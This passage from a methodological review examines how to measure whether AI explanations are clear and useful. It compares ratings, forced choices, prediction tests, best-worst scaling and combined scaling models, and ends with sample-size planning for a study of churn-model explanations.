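The version of SHAP affected clarity ratings, with the odds of "clear" ranging from 0.57 times the average for the worst version to 1.52 times for the best. Reviewers were also more confident with explanations than without. All eight estimates were in that direction, and for the version with the largest effect, the odds of a higher confidence answer were 1.58 times as high. No version reliably changed how often reviewers were right. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine's output without checking it.

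The study's accuracy estimates are imprecise, though. For the version that reviewers found clearest, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to about 66 to 80 per cent with them. Clarity and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.4 across the eight versions, but as in Hase and Bansal's data, the positive correlation could easily be due to chance. The study does show that confidence can rise noticeably without any detectable gain in accuracy.

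Ratings can also fail to reflect learning that took place. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people how one model worked and then introduced a related one, for instance a model of heart disease risk after one of diabetes risk. Their new explanations described how the second model differed from the first, for example that age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease. Two experiments, with 400 and 222 people, compared these with ordinary explanations of the second model and with no explanation of it.

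Wang and colleagues tested whether people could recall each factor's weight and say how the two models' factors were related. By their corrected thresholds, the kind of explanation made a significant difference in 10 of 14 comparisons of test results, but in only 2 of 28 comparisons of ratings for helpfulness, ease of use and how clear the relation was. In the accompanying interviews, people said the new explanations were useful but had a lot of numbers in them. Explanations that take more effort to read may teach people more without getting higher ratings.

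### What an easy explanation leaves out

Ratings of ease predict quite well whether people have taken in what an explanation states. They did so in an experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), where 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease. These were a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the structure of the whole model.

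For each explanation, participants judged one statement about its contents and one for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of overall feature importance doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular patient's risk.

People were right about the contents of the map 85 per cent of the time and of the importance chart 68 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the model's structure. These results matched the ratings, in which people judged the map and the chart easier to understand than the other two. But on statements about information the explanations left out, people did best with the counterfactual, at only 39 per cent, and significantly worse with the other three. They were most likely to infer information that wasn't there from the map and the chart, the two they had rated easier to understand.

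Readers could make the same mistake with the telephone explanations. Someone who understands every word of the charges explanation may still conclude that the type of contract affects the model's output most for customers in general, even though the text is only about one customer.

People who were right about an explanation's contents were more confident than those who were wrong. But with two of the four explanations, people who had read in something that wasn't there were more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't tell. Xuan and colleagues connect this with the *illusion of explanatory depth*, Rozenblit and Keil's term for people's belief that they understand a topic in far greater depth than they do. They also cite Chromik and colleagues, who found the illusion in people reading explanations of single predictions. Those readers drew conclusions about the whole model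 and overestimated how much they had learned. People therefore tend to misjudge their own understanding when they answer questions such as "How well do you understand this model?"

Part of this pattern may arise because people who find a counterfactual baffling answer "cannot infer" to everything. That answer would be wrong for the statement about what the counterfactual contains and right for the one about what it omits, which alone would make hard explanations look less misleading. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unconfident people used this answer more and found only a slight difference (1.95 times in eight questions, against an average of 1.88). But this check compares people with each other, so it doesn't rule out that everybody used the answer more often for the confusing explanations. The finding also depends a good deal on how the statements were worded, because each participant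 saw only one pair per explanation.

### Choices that can be wrong

Test choices are as simple as a forced choice but have a right answer, so a plausible explanation gets no credit unless people can use it. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often want to know what makes one component, or *unit*, of an image-recognition network respond.

Researchers could ask a crowd to rate descriptions of a unit in a model, but the ratings would only show how well each description fits the photographs the raters see. Suppose the ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show spotted dogs. Raters give the description "dogs" a 5 because it fits every picture. They can't tell from these photographs whether the unit fails to respond to dogs without spots, which would make the description too broad, or whether it also responds, less strongly, to dice, which would make the description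 incomplete.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* uses an image test with two photographs, one of which does not activate the network unit being explained. People did better on this test after studying real photographs than after studying synthetic images of what the unit responds to.

When a test asks people to choose between two options, its difficulty depends on the wrong one. If the right answer is a spotted dog and the wrong one is a bridge, a vague idea of "dogs" is enough, but if the wrong one is a plain dog, people need to have noticed the spots. Two studies can therefore report the same percentage of right answers for very different levels of understanding.

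*Word intrusion* is a similar test. A topic model sorts words that tend to occur in the same documents into lists, which people read to see what the documents are about. In the test, people see five words from one list and one word that belongs to another topic, and have to find the intruder. With six options instead of two, guessing is right 17 per cent of the time. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) used this test in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* and also had people rate from 1 to 3 how well the words in a list went together. At least 15 people judged each list.

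The two measures favoured different models. A well-established model, LDA, did better on ratings, while a newer neural one, D-VAE, did better on intrusion. Some individual lists got strikingly different results:

| Some of the words in the list | Rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, qtr | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board of directors | 2.60 | 23% |
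| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 2.00 | 23% |
| city, mayor, state, governor | 2.53 | 100% |

The top row comes from company results in a newspaper. People rated the list low because most wouldn't recognise the abbreviations, but an ordinary word probably still stood out among the abbreviations. People can pass this test without knowing what the topic is.

The list from death notices had the opposite problem. People could see that its words went together, but hardly anyone found the intruder. They could reasonably have picked "board of directors", which looks out of place among words of mourning but belongs there because companies publish condolences too. The wrong answers may therefore have come from people who understood the topic.

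Hoyle and colleagues also asked whether people knew the words. They did over 90 per cent of the time for LDA, but only 70 per cent of the time for D-VAE. Leaving out the answers of people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results on both measures. So some of the apparent fault in the lists came from readers not knowing the words, and an expert in finance might have rated the top row a 3.

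### When belief supplies the answer

In another test, people look at explanations from two models and choose the better model. The choice has a right answer because researchers know how well each model performs, but people may be able to find it without learning much from the explanations.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, blame *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. For example, more people reject the argument "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats, though both are equally valid. Similarly, someone comparing two models can pick one just because its highlighted words look sensible to her.

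One study used three models that answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. The good model usually found the right answer. The mediocre one scored about 20 points lower. The absurd one always pointed to the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Two methods, gradients and integrated gradients, highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each answer. Separate groups of people either chose the better of two models or predicted one model's answers.

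| Task | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the good model over the absurd one | 89% | 95% |
| Choose the good model over the mediocre one | 85% | 52% |
| Predict the good model's answers | 79% | 84% |
| Predict the absurd model's answers | 69% | 58% |

Against the absurd model, both methods did well, and integrated gradients did slightly but not significantly better. Against the mediocre model, people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance, and in about half of their comments they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. Testing only the easy comparison would have led to the wrong recommendation for anyone choosing between two fairly sensible models, as companies usually must.

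The bottom two rows show that prediction tests have the same weakness. When a model mostly gives the right answer, people can predict its output by answering the question themselves. That shortcut doesn't work for the absurd model, and the order of the two methods reversed. Without an explanation, people correctly predicted the absurd model's answer only 16 per cent of the time and gave the true answer 48 per cent, even though they saw the model's real output after every question.

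González and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal's forward test, which showed students no explanations beside the cases they had to predict. They argue that nobody can learn how a model behaves from so few examples, so people fall back on their own beliefs. They also object that every student predicted first without explanations and then with them.

The criticism is fair, but belief can't have inflated Hase and Bansal's scores in that test, because guessing the true answer gave no advantage on their balanced cases. If students did fall back on belief, their scores would have stayed low and hidden a real benefit. González and colleagues' design could instead inflate scores. Their participants saw the highlights on the passage they were working on, so some may have simply picked from the highlighted words. That is enough to predict the answer for that passage without any idea of how the model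 works.

### Why it still makes sense to ask

Prediction tests can also miss differences between explanations. Before the decision task, Buçinca and colleagues gave another 183 people almost the same photographs and explanations, but asked them to predict what the AI would decide. Participants were right 64 per cent of the time with each kind of explanation. From this test alone, a researcher would judge the two kinds equally good and not learn that one of them helps people catch errors.

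Preferences also changed between tasks. In the prediction task, 62 per cent of people preferred the example-based explanations, while in the decision task 63 per cent preferred the rule-based ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort is the reason. People found the rules harder work, and they have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can judge a meal by glancing at the list of ingredients.

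Eleven people then did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations had apparently made the participants pay attention.

So the people who studied the explanations closely preferred the kind that worked better in the decision task. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of explanations and the think-aloud group was tiny. But it suggests that a preference may be more informative when it comes from someone who has had to use the explanations than from someone who has skimmed them.

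Different tests can also give conflicting results. Hase and Bansal's prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032), but accuracy fell by 2.6 points in forward tests, which could be chance. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that did best on one kind of statement did badly on the other. Replacing a questionnaire with a single test therefore doesn't settle which explanation is better.

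An explanation can only help people who read it. An employee who finds the tenure explanation tiresome will soon stop looking at it, even if she could have predicted the model's output well after studying it. Buçinca and colleagues similarly think that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations, and they want researchers to collect these judgements alongside measures of performance.

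Some readers of an explanation aren't trying to predict the model. A refused loan applicant, for example, may never need to guess the bank's decision about anybody else. Part of the explanation's purpose is for her to feel that she got an answer, but the bank should still check that she can name a change that would get her the loan.

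## Combining the two formats and planning a study

Several formats between a single rating and a binary choice give readers something to compare an explanation with, while still recording how large a difference they see. A study can also collect ordinary ratings and choices, then fit them to one scale.

### Two ratings on one page

The simplest compromise is to show people both explanations and have them rate each one. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this for a program that draws conclusions about the weather and illegal activity at sea. The program reasons in logical steps, and the researchers made simpler explanations by leaving out repeated facts, the general rules that connect one fact to the next, or background knowledge. Each of the 123 people recruited online saw six pairs, with the simpler explanation always first, and rated both explanations from 1 to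 7 on five statements about satisfaction.

This gives a rating for each explanation and, for each person, the difference between their ratings of the two. People generally rated the more complex explanation higher, and in 10 of the 18 kinds of pair it scored significantly higher on all five statements. But extra detail didn't always help. One explanation of a heatwave forecast added that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which participants found obvious. When the explanations in a pair differed only in background knowledge of this sort, their ratings did not differ significantly.

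Seeing two texts together also helps people judge shared faults consistently. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, translators marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations. Their consistency in marking errors shared by two translations was 27 per cent when they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent when they saw them side by side. Both telephone explanations mention the month-to-month contract, so a reader who dislikes that phrase should mark both down.

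The main weakness is that the ratings no longer show what someone would think of an explanation seen alone. The fixed order is another problem in this study. Blom and colleagues checked for an order effect with 35 other people and found none, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small. They also acknowledge that they measured what people preferred, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

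### One answer with a direction and a strength

On a signed preference scale, the reader picks one number to show which text is better and by how much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people first rated each of two chatbot answers from 1 to 5. They then picked a number from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, to keep people from staying neutral, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

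The sign of each rating gives an ordinary forced choice, so recording strength as well loses no information. However, the majority vote and the average rating can favour different explanations. If six readers find the tenure explanation slightly better (1) and four find the charges explanation much better (−3), the tenure explanation wins by six votes to four, but the average is −0.6, which favours the charges explanation.

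That average is harder to trust if people mean different things by "much better", which is also a problem with ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected preferences for 40,476 pairs of chatbot answers. In the three parts of the data that one company managed, the averaged preferences clustered around 2 and −2. In the part that another company managed, they clustered around zero. The companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, or the questions in the last part may have been easier, so the answers really did differ less.

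People also find it hard to agree on how strong a preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which people still disagreed or had no overall preference. This filtering may be sensible for training a model on clear examples, but a study of explanations should report the figure from before filtering, because its researchers need to know whether readers disagree.

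### Picking the best and the worst of four

A company with many explanations to compare could use *best-worst scaling*, in which readers see four explanations at a time and pick the clearest and the least clear. If a reader picks A as the clearest and D as the least clear, A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

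An explanation's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst. If it appears 40 times and people pick it as best 18 times and as worst 6 times, it scores 45 − 15 = 30 per cent, or 0.30.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with nine-point ratings of how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. For each method, they randomly split the answers in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

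Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three sets of four per term, while rating scales needed ten ratings per term. However, three sets per term meant people read each term 12 times on average, compared with 10 for ratings. A word takes almost no time to read, but four telephone explanations come to about 150 words. So the method would probably save little or no work in a study of explanations, and readers would have to keep four similar texts in mind. Its scores are also purely relative, like those from forced choices.

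### Multiples of a reference

In *magnitude estimation*, the researcher gives a reference text a fixed score, such as 100, and readers score other texts in proportion to it. A text that seems twice as clear gets 200, and one that seems half as clear gets 50. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had people score the outputs of three text-generating systems together against such a reference. They compared this method with scoring one output at a time against the reference and with six-point ratings. Three people judged each output, and the table shows their agreement as an intraclass correlation.

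| Quality judged | Six-point rating | One at a time against a reference | Together against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These figures come from tasks that asked about one quality at a time. When people judged all three qualities in the same task, agreement with RankME fell to 0.11 for naturalness and 0.10 for overall quality. A researcher measuring clarity should therefore not ask about trust or usefulness on the same page.

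This format is hard to use because few readers could say whether one explanation is one and a half times or three times as clear as another. Readers who tend to give large multiples also pull up an ordinary average. If one reader answers 200 and another 50 against a reference of 100, their judgements should cancel out, but the average is 125. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. The result is still only a multiple of the reference, so the researcher can't tell whether people understand the text without knowing how well they understand the reference.

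### Fitting ratings and choices to one scale

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, developed a model that takes both kinds of answer, and tested it mostly on image quality. Applied to explanations, it gives each explanation *j* a clarity $\theta_j$ and uses Thurstone's formula for the choices. It assumes that ratings follow a straight line on the same scale. Person *i*'s rating of explanation *j* is

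$$r_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_j + e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is noise, which may be larger or smaller than the noise in the choices. A program then looks for the values that make all the ratings and choices together most likely. Choices depend only on the gaps between explanations, so they say nothing about $\alpha$. The ratings supply it, along with $\beta$, which says how many rating points one unit of clarity is worth.

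The same reasoning applies to Bradley-Terry scores. In the earlier example with three explanations, the list of raw column names scored 0, the charges explanation 0.41 and the tenure explanation 1.25. Suppose that other people rated the raw list 2.2 on average and the tenure explanation 3.9. The difference of 1.25 units then corresponds to 1.7 rating points, or 1.36 points per unit, so the charges explanation should get about 2.2 + 0.41 × 1.36 = 2.8. If the company wants an average rating of at least 3.5, only the tenure explanation is good enough.

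It would be wise to have people rate the charges explanation too. If it got 3.8 rather than 2.8, ratings and choices would probably measure different things, and no single scale would describe both. With only two explanations, this check is impossible because a straight line fits any two points. The choices then don't change the estimated levels, so the researcher may as well report the two results separately.

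Combining the formats doesn't always improve accuracy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried their model on Shah and colleagues' data from tasks with known answers. For distances between cities, the error was 0.258 with ratings, 0.304 with choices and 0.189 with both. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.785 with ratings, 0.953 with choices and 0.892 with both, so adding choices to ratings made the result worse. In their own area, ratings were 1.5 times as noisy as choices for one set of videos and 1.24 times as noisy for one set of images, but only 0.8 times as noisy for another. Like Shah and colleagues, they recommend a pilot study.

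Their model also treats every rating as independent. It has no term for someone like Paul, who rates everything generously, so a study in which each person gives several ratings should add that term.

Researchers who need to compare many explanations can save work by collecting ratings first. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) collects choices only between images with similar ratings, then fits the ratings and choices to one Thurstone scale. However, the choices can't correct mistakes in the coarse order that the ratings set. The model in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) combines scores with full or partial rankings from the same judges. It suits grant panels better than explanation studies because, as *Modeling Preferences* (2023) points out, it can't handle pairwise choices or judges who saw different items.

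### Trusting only the ratings that people agree on

The painting study by Zhao and colleagues, in which experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, used ratings more selectively. For each kind of painting and each quality, the researchers looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 whose ratings the five experts most agreed on, and used these paintings as anchors.

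The choices then set the order through *Elo* scores, which come from chess. Every painting starts at 1,500 points and takes points from each painting it beats, with more for a surprising win. The program goes through all the comparisons 150 times. After each pass it moves the anchors 15 per cent of the way back towards the scores that match their ratings. Finally, an S-shaped curve converts each painting's Elo score $q$ into a score between 1 and 5:

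$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

The anchors determine $a$ and $b$.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 when neither method used anchors. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both methods used the same anchors and the researchers chose the spacing between anchor levels partly to improve the agreement. If the anchors' ratings were wrong, both methods would reproduce the error.

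The method assumes that a rating is right when experts agree on it. With five experts, some ratings will match by chance, and readers can also agree on a wrong rating. The experts had studied reference paintings for every level before they started, so a 4 probably meant about the same thing to each of them, but strangers rating a telephone explanation have no such training.

The method also assumes that ratings and choices measure the same quality. In the medical data from Rossberg and colleagues, the ratings hardly differed, but two-thirds of the choices went to the plainer explanations. Merging those results into one score would have hidden this difference between ratings and choices.

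### A study of the telephone explanations

For two explanations, it is better to collect the answers in separate stages and not combine them. The study needs a single forest trained on all eight features that the two explanations cite between them, so that both describe the same model. Each stage also needs different customers, so that nobody judges a text they already know.

Each person first rates one explanation by answering "How clear is this explanation?" on a scale of five labelled points, from "not at all clear" to "extremely clear". Half the people get a charges explanation and half get a tenure explanation. The rating has to come before the comparison because a reader who has seen both explanations can no longer judge one as if it were the only one.

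In the choice stage, the reader then sees both explanations for each of five other customers and says which is clearer. The wording matches the rating question so that both stages measure the same quality. To counterbalance position, the tenure explanation appears on the left in three of the five pairs for half the readers and in two for the other half.

*Predict.* Finally, she studies new customers with the forest's outputs and explanations of the kind she rated at the start. She then predicts the output for 12 more customers without explanations. The forest outputs "leave" for half of them and, as in Hase and Bansal's test, is wrong for half. Prediction comes last because it makes people study the explanations closely, which might change their ratings and choices. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people preferred different explanations depending on the task.

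The drawback of this order is that all the readers have seen both kinds of explanation before they predict, which probably makes the two groups more alike. If prediction matters most, it's safer to test prediction on separate people who skip the choices. Another group that sees the customers and outputs without explanations would show whether either explanation helps at all.

After the fifth pair, each reader sees the first pair again with the sides swapped. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten others in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78 to 93 per cent of the time. One repeat per reader isn't enough to judge individuals, but it gives a rough estimate of how many readers were guessing. If 20 per cent of 70 readers change their answer, that estimate is accurate to within about 19 percentage points. The repeats shouldn't count towards the main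 result.

Attention checks should have an answer that no careful reader could dispute, such as a choice between a normal explanation and the same words in random order. Someone clicking at random passes one such check half the time, but all three of three checks only one time in eight. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mixed in terms they had already scored themselves, and discarded all the answers of anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent of these terms right. Blom and colleagues read people's written reasons and looked at how long they had taken, and kept 111 of 123 participants. Written reasons are now a weaker check, because participants can have a language model write sensible ones. Researchers should set the exclusion rule before seeing the results, and should never exclude people for preferring the less popular explanation.

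### How many people to recruit

Detecting a 60 to 40 preference takes about 194 independent choices. When each person makes five choices, the study needs the same correction as for repeated ratings, known as the *design effect*. With a correlation of 0.2 within people, it is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The study therefore needs

$$194 \times 1.8 \approx 350$$

choices, or five from each of 70 people. A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. The spread between people that Rossberg and colleagues found in their telephone choices works out at about 0.19.

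| Choices per person | Design effect | Total choices | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 234 | 117 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 350 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 550 | 55 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 940 | 47 |

Increasing the number of choices per person from one to five reduces the required sample by 124 people, but increasing it from five to ten reduces it by only 15 more. The study needs at least 39 people, however many choices each person makes. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the study would need 86 people making five choices each. Blom and colleagues lost about a tenth of their participants, so it would be sensible to recruit 80 people and expect to keep about 72.

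Choices about the same customer can also be correlated. If that correlation were 0.05, using ten customers with 35 choices about each would raise the study's design effect from 1.8 to 3.5. Using 70 customers with five choices about each would raise it to 2.0. Rossberg and colleagues found no such correlation in the telephone data, but a program writes these explanations, so using more customers takes almost no extra work.

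Seventy-two people are enough for the forced choices but not for detecting small differences in ratings, because each explanation gets only 36 ratings. If these have a standard deviation of 1, each average is accurate to within about a third of a point, which is enough to tell a 4 from a 3. But the study would reliably detect a difference between the two explanations only if it were at least about two-thirds of a point.

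The prediction stage needs the most participants. Suppose people are right about 65 per cent of the time and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. With 36 people in each group making 12 predictions each, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between groups. The largest gain that Hase and Bansal found for any explanation was 11 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 63 people per group, and a 5-point difference about 250. A researcher who can't recruit that many people should call the prediction stage a pilot, and shouldn't report a non-significant result as evidence that the explanations work equally well.

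### Matching the protocol to the question

Few studies need all three stages. The table shows which stage answers each question and what readers of the study need to know to judge the result.

| Question | Protocol | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation is clearer? | Preference choices between pairs, with the sides counterbalanced | Share of picks with its 95% interval; numbers of people, choices and cases; correlation within people; how many switched on repeated pairs; length of each text |
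| Is it clear enough? | Ratings from people who have seen only one explanation, against a standard set in advance | Exact wording of the question; how many people gave each answer; average with its 95% interval; the standard and the reason for it |
| Can people use it? | Predictions for new cases with the explanation hidden, compared with a group that had no explanation | Accuracy in each group with its 95% interval; accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong; score expected from guessing; whether people had seen the other explanation |
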